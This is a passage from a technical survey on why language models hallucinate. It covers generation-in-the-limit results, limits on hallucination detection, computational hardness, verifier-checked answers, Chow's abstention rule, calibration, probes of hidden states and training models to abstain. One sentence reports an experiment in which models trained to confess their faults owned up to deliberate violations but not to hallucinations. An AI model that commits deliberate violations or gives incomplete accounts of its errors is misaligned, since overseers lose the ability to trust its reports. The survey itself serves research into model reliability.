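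A label also has to concern the right statement. If a learner may ask about only ten numbers and all ten are true, it faces the same problem with the rest. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, prove a related result about generation without breadth. Finitely many questions about whether particular strings belong to the true language do not let a generator succeed on any more collections of languages, but unlimited questions do. The additional collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could hold all their candidate languages.

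### Automated detection of hallucinations

A separate program could instead check whether a model hallucinates. Amin Karbasi and colleagues study such a detector in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can output any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model can output anything false. The paper proves that this is possible from true examples alone exactly when identification is possible.

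A learner that can identify the truth can detect hallucinations by checking the model's possible outputs against the truth one by one. A learner with a working detector could also identify the truth, by testing each candidate as if it were a model. The detector would flag any candidate that contains a falsehood, and the examples would rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement. The first candidate to pass both tests would be the truth. So if a detector worked in the missing-number example, a learner could identify the truth there, which the adversary's trick shows is impossible.

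With labelled falsehoods, the detector only has to report hallucination once it finds that the model can output one of them. If the model can output any falsehood, the detector will eventually see that falsehood labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works when some labels are wrong, and how much computation it takes.

They connect the theorem with experiments in which language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers and improved with human feedback. The connection is loose because the theorem is about whether a model can ever hallucinate, not whether a particular answer is false. A detector judging a single statement could label it false until it appears among the true examples. Its label would eventually be correct, but it would reject every true statement it hadn't yet seen. A useful detector has to judge new statements more accurately,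 and may be able to do so with other evidence, such as the entropy scores that Mason and Anand tested.

### How many examples and how many mistakes

A guarantee "in the limit" doesn't bound how many examples a generator needs before it stops making mistakes. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples are enough when any candidate on a finite list could be the true one and an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The number depends on the size of the largest finite overlap between candidates, because once the adversary has revealed everything the remaining candidates share, any new statement is false under at least one of them.

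For regular languages, this number can grow extremely fast. With three candidates, each recognizable by a three-state machine over a two-letter alphabet, the upper bound is 2²⁷, or about 134 million examples. A fourth candidate raises it to 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Arenas and colleagues also construct lists for which the number of examples actually needed grows double-exponentially.

They also explain why no program can calculate how many examples are enough for context-free languages. Given any program that halts after t steps, they can construct two grammars that have exactly 2ᵗ strings in common. A limit on the number of shared strings would also limit how long the program could run before halting, so anyone who could always calculate that limit could solve the halting problem.

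Butoi and Cotterell showed that questions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but they also found a case where questions hardly help. It has ten candidate languages and ten symbols. Each candidate allows one symbol to appear any number of times and requires each of the other nine to appear exactly once. Any two candidates share all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten symbols. In the worst case, each question rules out only one candidate, so two remain after eight questions, and the generator may still need more than 3.6 million examples. A ninth question would identify the language without any examples.

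Butoi and Cotterell prove that if at most k of the examples are false, the generator needs at most k extra examples per candidate. With ten candidates and up to 1,000 false examples, that is at most 10,000 more. The generator must know k in advance, and the result doesn't cover wrong answers to the generator's questions.

These numbers describe when the last mistake can happen, not how many mistakes there are. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of two candidates that share a finite number of statements. If they share a million, a generator can name all of those before it may have to guess, so its only mistake may come at step 1,000,001.

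For any finite list, they prove that a generator can keep its total number of mistakes to at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that is nine mistakes, even if the game never ends. The method is a weighted vote:

1. Every candidate starts with one vote. The generator names the unseen statement whose candidates have the most votes in total.
2. When the next true example arrives, the generator drops every candidate that doesn't contain it.
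3. It doubles the votes of every candidate that contains the example but not the statement it has just named.

The generator chose a statement with at least as many votes as the example, so it removes at least as many votes as it adds, and the total never rises. The true candidate's votes double with every mistake. After ten mistakes it would have 1,024 votes, more than the 1,000 that existed at the start, so the generator can make at most nine mistakes.

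The same generator also makes its last mistake as early as any generator can guarantee. On an infinite list, making few mistakes conflicts with making the last one early. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a generator can keep the number of mistakes roughly proportional to the logarithm of the true candidate's position on the list. But a generator that meets the deadlines Charikar and Pabbaraju proved for the last mistake can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to the position itself. Even nine mistakes in an endless run can matter to users, because they cannot tell whether the ninth has already happened.

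### Accepting some errors or some gaps

Another option is to let a generator keep making errors, as long as they are rare. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, limit the long-run share of steps at which it errs. If it errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes infinitely many errors, but their share approaches zero. They prove that allowing errors at a rate that approaches zero makes generation possible for some collections where it otherwise isn't. For every higher rate, they construct a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. All these collections are uncountable, since countable ones never require infinitely many errors.

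They also prove that for some collections a generator may never produce a single correct statement. For example, suppose there is an endless list of people and any combination of birthdays is possible. Whenever the generator names a date for someone, the adversary can choose a different date as the true one and reveal it next. The generator must always name something in this game. If it could abstain, it would avoid every error here, but would never name a birthday it hadn't already seen.

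Letting the generator leave out some true statements is more promising. Kleinberg and Wei proved in earlier work, summarized in their *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), that for every countable list, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still name at least half of all true statements over the course of the game. They measure this share along a fixed ranking of the statements. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows the truth from the start, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. If the generator could output nine statements per example, the limit would rise to 90%. This result is compatible with the impossibility of breadth, because the generator may leave out infinitely many truths and gets credit for everything it says during an endless stream of examples.

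A generator that covers half of all truths can still leave large gaps. Suppose a generator skips 10 numbers in a row starting at 2¹⁰, 11 starting at 2¹¹, and so on. The skipped numbers make up a vanishing share of the total, but the gaps grow without limit. In a language model, such a gap might be a whole topic. Kleinberg and Wei therefore measure coverage within every sufficiently large region. By this stricter measure, the best coverage a generator can guarantee is zero for some lists and still half for others.

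When statements vary along a single dimension, one generator can achieve the best possible guarantee whichever candidate is true. With two or more dimensions, such as topic and style, achieving the best guarantee if one candidate is true may require a weaker guarantee if another is. The generator's designers then have to decide which candidates matter most.

Most of this research sets no limit on computation, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) observes. That paper proves that when the generator's memory is limited, how much of the truth the generator can cover depends on how much memory it has.

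## What computational hardness rules out

A model may have all the information it needs to answer a question but not enough time to compute the answer, as when someone asks for the prime factors of a very large number. Training may also take too long to find an error-free model, even if one exists and the developers have plenty of data and feedback. And a model that has produced an answer may have no quick way to check whether that answer is right. A task can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. A model that can't find an answer can still avoid an error if it can detect that it hasn't found one.

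### Questions that are too hard to answer

In an appendix to their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give an example based on encryption. Two people share a secret key that encrypts any message into a ciphertext and decrypts it again. Each prompt is the question "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the ciphertext of a message picked at random. The valid responses are the original message and "I don't know", and any other message is an error. The source text always gives the right message, as if people with the key had written it.

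Each training example pairs a ciphertext with its message, so a learner with unlimited time could work out the answers by trying every key until one fitted all the pairs. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. By contrast, no amount of computation could recover unpublished birthdays from the data.

A cipher is secure if no efficient program can tell a ciphertext paired with its true message from a ciphertext paired with a wrong one much better than by guessing. This is the "Is it valid?" task in another form. If an efficient model gave higher probabilities to the right messages, anyone could use those probabilities to break the cipher. Kalai and colleagues measure the success of such an attack by a number β (beta), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A program "β-breaks"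 the cipher if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2. For any model whose probabilities don't β-break the cipher, their general theorem gives:

error rate ≥ 1 − β − 2 ÷ (number of possible messages − 1) − δ

With a million possible messages and a β of 1%, the error rate is at least about 99% minus δ, so a model with a small δ must get nearly every decryption wrong. The table shows how abstaining changes the error rate for models that can do no better than guess (so β is about 0).

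| Model | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses a random message | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Abstains 90% of the time and otherwise guesses | 90% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The source never abstains here, so every abstention adds to δ. Post-training can move a model from the first row to the last without making it any better at decryption.

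The bound assumes that no efficient program can break the cipher, which nobody has proved for any practical cipher with a short, reusable key. If someone found a way to classify 99% of the pairs correctly, β would be 0.98 and the bound would fall to about 2%. Giving the model the key would remove the difficulty.

### Finding an error-free model in a reasonable time

Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm for learning from validity feedback needs only polynomially many labels, but it may still be slow. Each round includes a search for the best-fitting model that cannot produce any forbidden output, and they count this search as a single step. They also count drawing an output from a model, or checking whether a model could produce a given output, as a single step. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time only if it is given a fast solver for the search.

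Nobody has a solver like this for large neural networks. Ordinary training improves a network in small steps and doesn't guarantee the best fit. A standard language model also gives every possible text some probability above zero, so no setting of its parameters strictly satisfies the requirement. Developers would have to block outputs below some probability to meet it. The 2025 preprint, which shares an author, Adam Kalai, with the earlier paper, describes the earlier method as efficient in its use of data but not in computation.

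Hanneke and colleagues also consider a relaxed goal, since a class may contain no useful model that is error-free. The learner is now compared with the best model whose error rate is at most, say, 1%, and its own error rate may slightly exceed that limit. Their algorithm starts with all the models that fit the true examples well enough. It draws outputs from this group, checks them with the oracle, and drops the models that produce too many errors.

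If the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the proof guarantees that each unsuccessful round removes at least 0.02% of the remaining models. A group of a million models would then last at most about 69,000 rounds. But the number of possible settings for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters is about 4.8 billion digits long, and no computer could go through them one by one. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm exists for the relaxed goal, even if the learner can use a solver for the original search whose running time isn't counted.

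That question appears open. Rittler and Chaudhuri reduced the number of examples and labels needed in easier cases, but their bounds don't cover running time. Their methods also rely on finding the best-fitting model.

Kalavasis and colleagues have more to say about running time in a related problem, where the learner sees only true examples and has to generate all true statements equally often. One of their algorithms makes its own false examples:

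1. Ask a solver for any rule that accepts all the true examples. It will probably accept far too much else.
2. Draw random strings that the rule accepts. If true strings are a tiny share of these, the ones drawn are almost certainly false, so label them false without asking anyone.
3. Ask the solver for a new rule that accepts the true examples and rejects the strings just labelled false.
4. Keep only the strings that every rule so far accepts, and repeat from step 2.

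Each round at least halves the set of accepted strings, so for strings of n bits the algorithm needs at most about n rounds. It stops when that set is no longer vastly larger than the set of true strings, and another learning method then removes most of the remaining false strings.

Step 2 is difficult because drawing a random string that satisfies many rules at once can be much harder than drawing one that satisfies a single rule. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the learner cannot always succeed without being able to do this. They construct a class of rules for which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to generate the true strings, even though fitting a rule to labelled examples and drawing strings from any single rule are both fast.

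Their proof assumes that a certain type of digital signature is secure. A digital signature is a code attached to a message that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A learner that could generate new signed messages from examples could forge signatures. The result doesn't settle the question Hanneke and colleagues left open, because this learner gets no validity feedback. But it shows that a fast solver for fitting the data isn't always enough.

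### More mistakes for fast generators

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold's weighted vote limits a generator's mistakes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate languages, but may take very long to compute. Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, asked how well a generator can do in polynomial time.

In one of their cases, adapted here, each output is a setting of 100 switches. A setting is valid if it satisfies a hidden rule with three alternatives, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 20 is on". There are about 1.3 million such rules, so the weighted vote makes at most 20 mistakes. Keeping a tally for 1.3 million rules is easy, but searching about 10³⁰ settings for an unseen one with the most votes is slow.

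Jimenez and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no polynomial-time generator can keep its number of mistakes within any polynomial in the number of switches. A fast generator can succeed when each rule has only two alternatives. It lists every two-alternative rule that fits the examples, then uses a known fast method to find a new setting that satisfies them all. With three alternatives, this search becomes a version of 3-SAT, a standard example of a problem with no known fast solution.

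The theorem implies that mistakes keep accumulating over a long game, but not that the error rate is high, since a random setting satisfies a three-alternative rule seven times out of eight. Jimenez and colleagues also show that generating can be easier than judging, because a generator can choose safe strings while a classifier has to judge whatever it receives. Under a slightly stronger assumption, there are collections for which a fast generator makes few mistakes but no fast program can learn to classify strings as valid or invalid.

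A generator that has to be fast can make far more mistakes than one that can be slow. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a random oracle, an idealized function whose random values a program can only look up one at a time. A secret seed determines a random value for each positive integer, and a valid output pairs an integer with its value. A generator with unlimited lookups can search for an integer that has the same value under every seed still possible, so it never makes a mistake. A generator limited to polynomially many lookups per output has to guess, and for some seeds its expected number of mistakes is exponential in the seed's length. Li and colleagues leave open whether natural classes of languages behave this way.

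Both papers count it as a mistake to repeat an example that the adversary has already revealed. A generator that only repeated known truths would therefore fail at every step, even though it never stated a falsehood. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) defines a hard learning problem in terms that explicitly require outputs to be neither invalid nor too close to the training examples. Hardness can make it impossible to produce such outputs within a time limit, but a model can still repeat what it has learned or abstain.

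### Checking an answer before giving it

Finding the factors of a large number can be very hard, but checking them is easy. To factor 8,051, a program might have to try many numbers, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Suppose a language model proposes factors and a program releases them only if their product is right. The combined system abstains when no proposal passes, so it never gives a wrong factorization, even if 99% of the model's proposals are wrong.

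With an exact checker, unlike an imperfect one, extra attempts add no errors, so the model can keep trying for as long as its computing budget allows. More computation then means fewer abstentions.

The check has to cover the whole question, however. If a user asks for the prime factors of 3,003, the answer "21 and 143" has the right product, but neither number is prime, so the program also needs to test each factor for primality. One common random test lets a composite number pass with a probability of at most one in four, so 50 independent rounds reduce the risk to less than one in 10³⁰. Some slower tests are never wrong.

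*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) points out that generating an output that meets a constraint can be NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution) even when the constraint is quick to check. A model with a perfect checker may therefore abstain most of the time because it can't find an answer that passes.

### Machine-checked proofs

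This method works for any claim that has a formal proof, not just for factoring. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. A system that stated a theorem only after this check would not depend on the model's own judgment of its proof. If the checker is sound, it rejects every faulty proof, however many the model proposes.

But the checker only establishes that the proof is valid for the formal statement. Someone, often the model, must first translate the user's question into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give zero. Suppose a user asks whether any real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. The ordinary answer is no, but a literal translation into Lean can be proved, because x = 0 satisfies the equation there. The system would then wrongly tell the user yes, even though the proof is correct.

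Software has the same problem. A programmer might ask for a program that sorts a list and receive one with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy the formal statement, which doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

Showing the formal statement to the user helps if the user can read it. A system could accept only questions that users have already written formally, which would remove the translation step but exclude most people's questions. Many everyday claims, such as claims about people's birthdays, have no formal proof to check.

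### Claims without a short certificate

A certificate is information that lets someone check an answer quickly, such as the factors of a number. If a school asks whether it can schedule 40 lessons in 30 time slots without clashes, a working timetable is a certificate for "yes", but there may be no certificate for "no". A program can rule out many of the roughly 10⁵⁹ possible assignments at once, but computer scientists believe that some problems of this kind have no short proof of impossibility. A cautious system would answer "yes" when it found a timetable and otherwise often have to abstain, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

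Unlimited time isn't always enough to answer undecidable questions. For example, no program can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A solution is easy to check once found. Nobody knew for decades whether 42 was the sum of three cubes (allowing negative numbers), until mathematicians found a solution with 17-digit numbers in 2019. But not every equation without a solution can have a program-checkable proof that it has none. If every one did, a program could alternate between searching for a solution and searching for a proof, and would eventually settle every equation. A system that always stops and never errs must therefore abstain on some equations, as Imamura showed for formal theories.

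A generator may also generate correctly without being able to certify that it has succeeded. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) shows that these two tasks are fundamentally different, even when the generator can query whether particular strings are valid.

| Question | Finding the answer | Checking a proposed answer | What an error-free system can do |
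|---|---|---|---|
| What is the product of two large numbers? | Easy | Easy | Always answer |
| What are the prime factors of a large number? | Believed hard | Easy | Answer whenever it finds them |
| What message does this ciphertext hide, without the key? | Believed hard | Believed hard | Abstain |
| Is this formal statement a theorem? | Impossible in general | Easy if it comes with a formal proof | Answer when it finds a proof or a disproof |
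| Can these lessons fit into these slots? | Can be hard | Easy for "yes", can be hard for "no" | Answer "yes" with a timetable, and "no" only with a proof |

Computational hardness limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it doesn't force the model to state falsehoods. It also limits how precisely a model can learn when to abstain. Suppose a model had a rule for abstaining on exactly the yes-or-no questions it would otherwise get wrong. Anyone could use that rule to find the right answers, because the opposite of the model's answer is correct whenever the rule applies. Computing the rule is therefore about as hard as answering the questions.

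Suppose 1,000 prompts each ask a model to decrypt a single "yes" or "no" without the key, and the model always says "yes" and is right 500 times. If the cipher is secure, no efficient rule can reliably pick out those 500 prompts. A cruder rule, to abstain whenever a prompt asks for decryption without the key, should be easy to learn from a few examples if such requests are easy to recognize. This rule prevents all 500 errors but also loses the 500 answers the model would have got right by luck.

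## Deciding when to abstain, and what it costs in correct answers

A model that abstains whenever it might be wrong also withholds some answers that would have been right. How many it withholds depends on how much error its developers will accept and how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is better than abstaining when

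p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold | Right answers lost per further error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 99 |

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, set out this rule for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed pages. At any given error rate, no other rule abstains less often. The last column of the table follows from Chow's formula for the trade-off. If developers raise the threshold slightly above 90%, the model withholds answers that are 90% likely to be right, so it loses nine right answers for every error it avoids. As the threshold rises, the model loses more right answers for each additional error it avoids.

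Any finite penalty L for a wrong answer gives a confidence threshold below 100%, so it allows some errors. Chow's rule limits these to 1/(1 + L) of the answers given, or 10% when L is 9. It rules them out only if the model is certain of every answer it gives.

Developers can build these scores into training rewards, and test designers can state the penalty in the question. But the rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. When Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not the best rule when estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. If a model were 90% confident about both capitals and birthdays but right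 far more often about capitals, it would need a higher threshold for birthdays.

### Calibration and discrimination

Even a perfectly calibrated model may lose many correct answers when it abstains to avoid errors. Suppose two such models each get 75 of 100 questions right. One is 75% sure of every answer. The other is certain of 50 answers, all of them right, and 50% sure of the other 50, of which 25 are right. To avoid every error, the first model has to abstain on all 100 questions and loses 75 correct answers, while the second can abstain on just the 50 it is unsure of and loses 25.

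| | Evenly confident model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 right, 25 wrong | 75 right, 25 wrong |
| Error rate of 5% | 15 right, 5 wrong, 80 abstentions | 55 right, 5 wrong, 40 abstentions |
| No errors | 100 abstentions | 50 right, 50 abstentions |

The split model can eliminate its errors by abstaining, but it loses a third of its right answers. The evenly confident model is equally confident in every answer, so it can only abstain at random. If it answers a random fifth of the questions, its errors fall to 5% of all questions, but a quarter of the answers it gives are still wrong.

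Developers may care more about that last figure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes Chow's approach, which assigns a penalty to each error, from one that maximizes coverage while capping the share of errors among the answers given. The evenly confident model can meet a 5% cap only by never answering.

Chow also proved that if a system's probabilities are accurate, we can calculate its error rate from how often it abstains at each threshold, without checking any answers. The evenly confident model's 75% confidence in each answer correctly implies 25 errors in 100 answers, but we can't use that confidence to identify which answers are wrong.

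Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The evenly confident model has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the split model has an AUROC of 0.83.

### What a lower error rate costs

Real models rarely divide their answers as neatly as the split model does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Right answers tended to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped heavily, as in the real models Nakkiran and colleagues had tested. Yona and colleagues then adjusted the scores to make the simulated model almost perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC was 0.71, and cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding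 52% of its right answers.

The error rate here is a share of all questions. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model would answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly and abstain on the other 59, so about one in eight of its answers would be wrong. With the same overlap between scores, the model would lose roughly 30% of its right answers at an error rate of 10%, and roughly 85% at an error rate of 1%. Reducing errors to 5% of the answers it gives would mean losing about 97% of its right answers.

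The share of right answers lost falls quickly as a model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues calculate that the same cut in error rate, from 25% to 5%, would discard about 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. The loss also falls as models learn more facts. A model that started with an error rate of 10% and had the same overlap between scores could reach 5% by giving up about 20% of its right answers.

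In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when writing biographies.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that this limit may be fundamental. They cite an experiment in which models trained to confess their own faults learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations, perhaps because nothing inside them marked the hallucinations as errors. This result is suggestive, but it does not prove that better training would fail. Some of the AUROC figures also come from models that are several generations old.

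### Answering only where no error is possible

A learner can also decide when to abstain without using confidence scores. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes one that never makes an error when it answers. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns one of two labels to every possible input. This requires one of the hypotheses to be exactly right. The learner discards every hypothesis that mislabels a training example. It then labels a new input if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise abstains. The true hypothesis is never discarded, so any label they all agree on is correct.

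No other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. When two remaining hypotheses disagree, either could be true, and any answer would be wrong under at least one of them. The learner must therefore abstain even if 999 remaining hypotheses agree and one disagrees.

If the list is finite, El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee a minimum coverage. Let H be the number of hypotheses or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. Then:

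coverage ≥ 1 − (0.69 × H + ln(1/chance of failure)) ÷ number of examples

The table applies this to 1,000 hypotheses, with at least 1,000 possible inputs and a 1% chance of failure. The last column shows the standard guarantee for a learner that picks any remaining hypothesis and always answers.

| Training examples | Error-free learner: minimum coverage | Learner that always answers: maximum error rate |
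|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 0.012% |

With 1,000 examples, eliminating an error rate of about 1% could therefore require abstaining on up to 70% of questions. This is because the error-free guarantee depends on the number of hypotheses, while the ordinary one depends only on the logarithm of that number. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that their guarantee is close to the best possible, since coverage is about this low for some lists of hypotheses.

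If the list of hypotheses is infinite, coverage can fall to zero. In their example, the inputs are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like )(. The hypotheses are all the straight lines dividing the plane, and the true line runs between the arcs. Because each arc is curved, a new point always lies outside the region enclosed by the points already seen on its arc. Some line that fits all the examples therefore puts the new point on the wrong side, so the error-free learner must abstain on every new point, however many examples it has. Yet a learner that always answered, using any line that fits the examples, would soon be right nearly every time.

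This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage improves with more data if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They also give a fast way to apply the rule when the classifiers are straight lines. The method adds the new point to the examples with each label in turn, and abstains if a line can fit the examples both times.

A more serious limitation for language models is the assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right and that the training data contain no mistakes. Wiener and El-Yaniv drop this assumption in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011). They show that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the best hypothesis on the list wherever it answers, and that it needs to abstain less as data accumulate. But the best hypothesis may make errors, and the method requires a search that can be too slow to carry out exactly.

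### Error-free abstention on birthdays

The same rule applies to birthdays, with 365 possible answers instead of two. If birthdays can occur in any combination, all 365 dates remain possible for anyone the training data don't cover, so an error-free model must abstain on all of those people.

By Turing's estimate, if the singleton rate is 20% and users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data, about 20% of questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has not seen, so the model can answer about 80%. Guessing on the rest would succeed once in 365 tries, adding about 0.05 percentage points to its accuracy. Abstaining on these questions therefore removes nearly all the errors and loses almost no correct answers.

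Abstaining loses far fewer correct answers here than in the simulation by Yona and colleagues because this model has a perfect record of what it has seen. A neural network may have stored a date poorly after seeing it once, or it may confuse someone absent from its training data with someone who has a similar name. To approach the ideal, a language model needs a signal that separates the facts it has learned from its guesses.

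### Evidence from repeated samples

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Two random guesses at a birthday have only a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to use this. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They tried it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows error rates calculated from their published scores.

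| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% | 33% |

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, removing 68% of errors would also remove about 38% of the right answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost only 14%, so they separated right from wrong answers considerably better than the simulated model. However, about 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave after the check were wrong, mostly because the model had made the same mistake twice. More samples might expose some of these errors, but not those that a model repeats every time. The check also takes extra computation, since the model must run three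 times for each question.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an output, might contain information about its errors that does not appear in its answers. Researchers test this with probes, simple programs that predict from the hidden states whether an answer is right.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50 questions with known answers, fed each model both right and wrong answers, and averaged the difference between the hidden states. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in the direction of this average difference. This method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

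But the direction depended on the type of question. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for science questions and for common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, and a direction learned from science questions did not help with misconceptions, as it would have if it were a single internal signal of truth. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that Armstrong and colleagues now see less value in the internal signal.

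Probes also have a smaller advantage over baselines stronger than a single probability. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information available from a model's outputs into one detector. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, so most of what the hidden states revealed about errors was already available from the outputs.

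Two other studies suggest the same, though neither concerns recalled facts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from given premises, and traced the model's verdict from its hidden states to its answer. The hidden states often contained the correct verdict, which was lost only at the last step, when the model turned it into an answer. Better training or a better way of reading the output might recover such verdicts without a probe. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked for passages in which a model contradicted a document it was given. Probes of Mistral-7B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.64, while a detector that did not use the hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83.

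Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that models represent the truth internally and researchers need better probes to find it, but they doubt that this representation covers the full range of obscure facts. Newer results support their doubt, because the internal signals found so far are weak, specific to one kind of question, or mostly available from the outputs alone. However, current methods could be missing a signal that exists, and further training could create one.

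### Expressing uncertainty instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that models answer even when they are unsure and state how unsure they are. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. Abstaining on all 100 avoids 40 errors but also loses 60 right answers. If the model instead gives all 100 with a suitable hedge, users get the 60 right answers and a warning that any answer may be wrong. Yona and colleagues redefine hallucinations as confident errors, so they would not count the 40 hedged errors.

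Adding the same hedge to every answer would be useless. The proposed alternative, called faithful uncertainty, is to match the wording of each answer to the model's confidence in it. Confidence is measured by sampling several answers and counting how many do not contradict the one given. Wording is measured by how likely a reader would think it is that the answer is true. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

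Some researchers argue that faithful uncertainty is more achievable than freedom from error, because it requires a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence, not its answers to be correct. It also lets users decide for themselves whether to rely on an answer. This is useful because, under Chow's rule, the right confidence threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the user often knows better than the model. A stated confidence of 80% may be enough for somebody doing a crossword but not for somebody checking the capacity of an elevator.

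However, hedging does not eliminate hallucinations, even under the new definition. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, faithful uncertainty requires it to sound sure. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can remove them. Hedging doesn't improve discrimination either. The model that is equally confident in every answer could truthfully add "I'm 75% sure" to each one, but its users would still have to check them all.

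Some users will also ignore the hedge. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from people who disregard warnings. The same applies to software that copies a date into a database without the hedge. Hedging is therefore most useful when somebody can check the answer or weigh the risk, and abstaining is safer when nobody would check a false answer before using it.

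Either behavior requires training, and Yona and colleagues point out two difficulties. A model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name instead of when it is uncertain. A fixed set of training examples may also teach a model to say "I don't know" about facts it has learned, or to sound sure of facts it hasn't. This is because the right response depends on which facts that particular model has learned, and can change as training continues.

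## Teaching abstention with labelled examples

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to show it training examples that pair some questions with their answers and others with "I don't know". Developers must first find out which of the answers the model has already learned.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question several times and compare its answers with the correct one.
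2. Label the question "known" if the share of right answers reaches a cutoff, and "unknown" otherwise.
3. Pair each known question with a correct answer and each unknown question with an abstention.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

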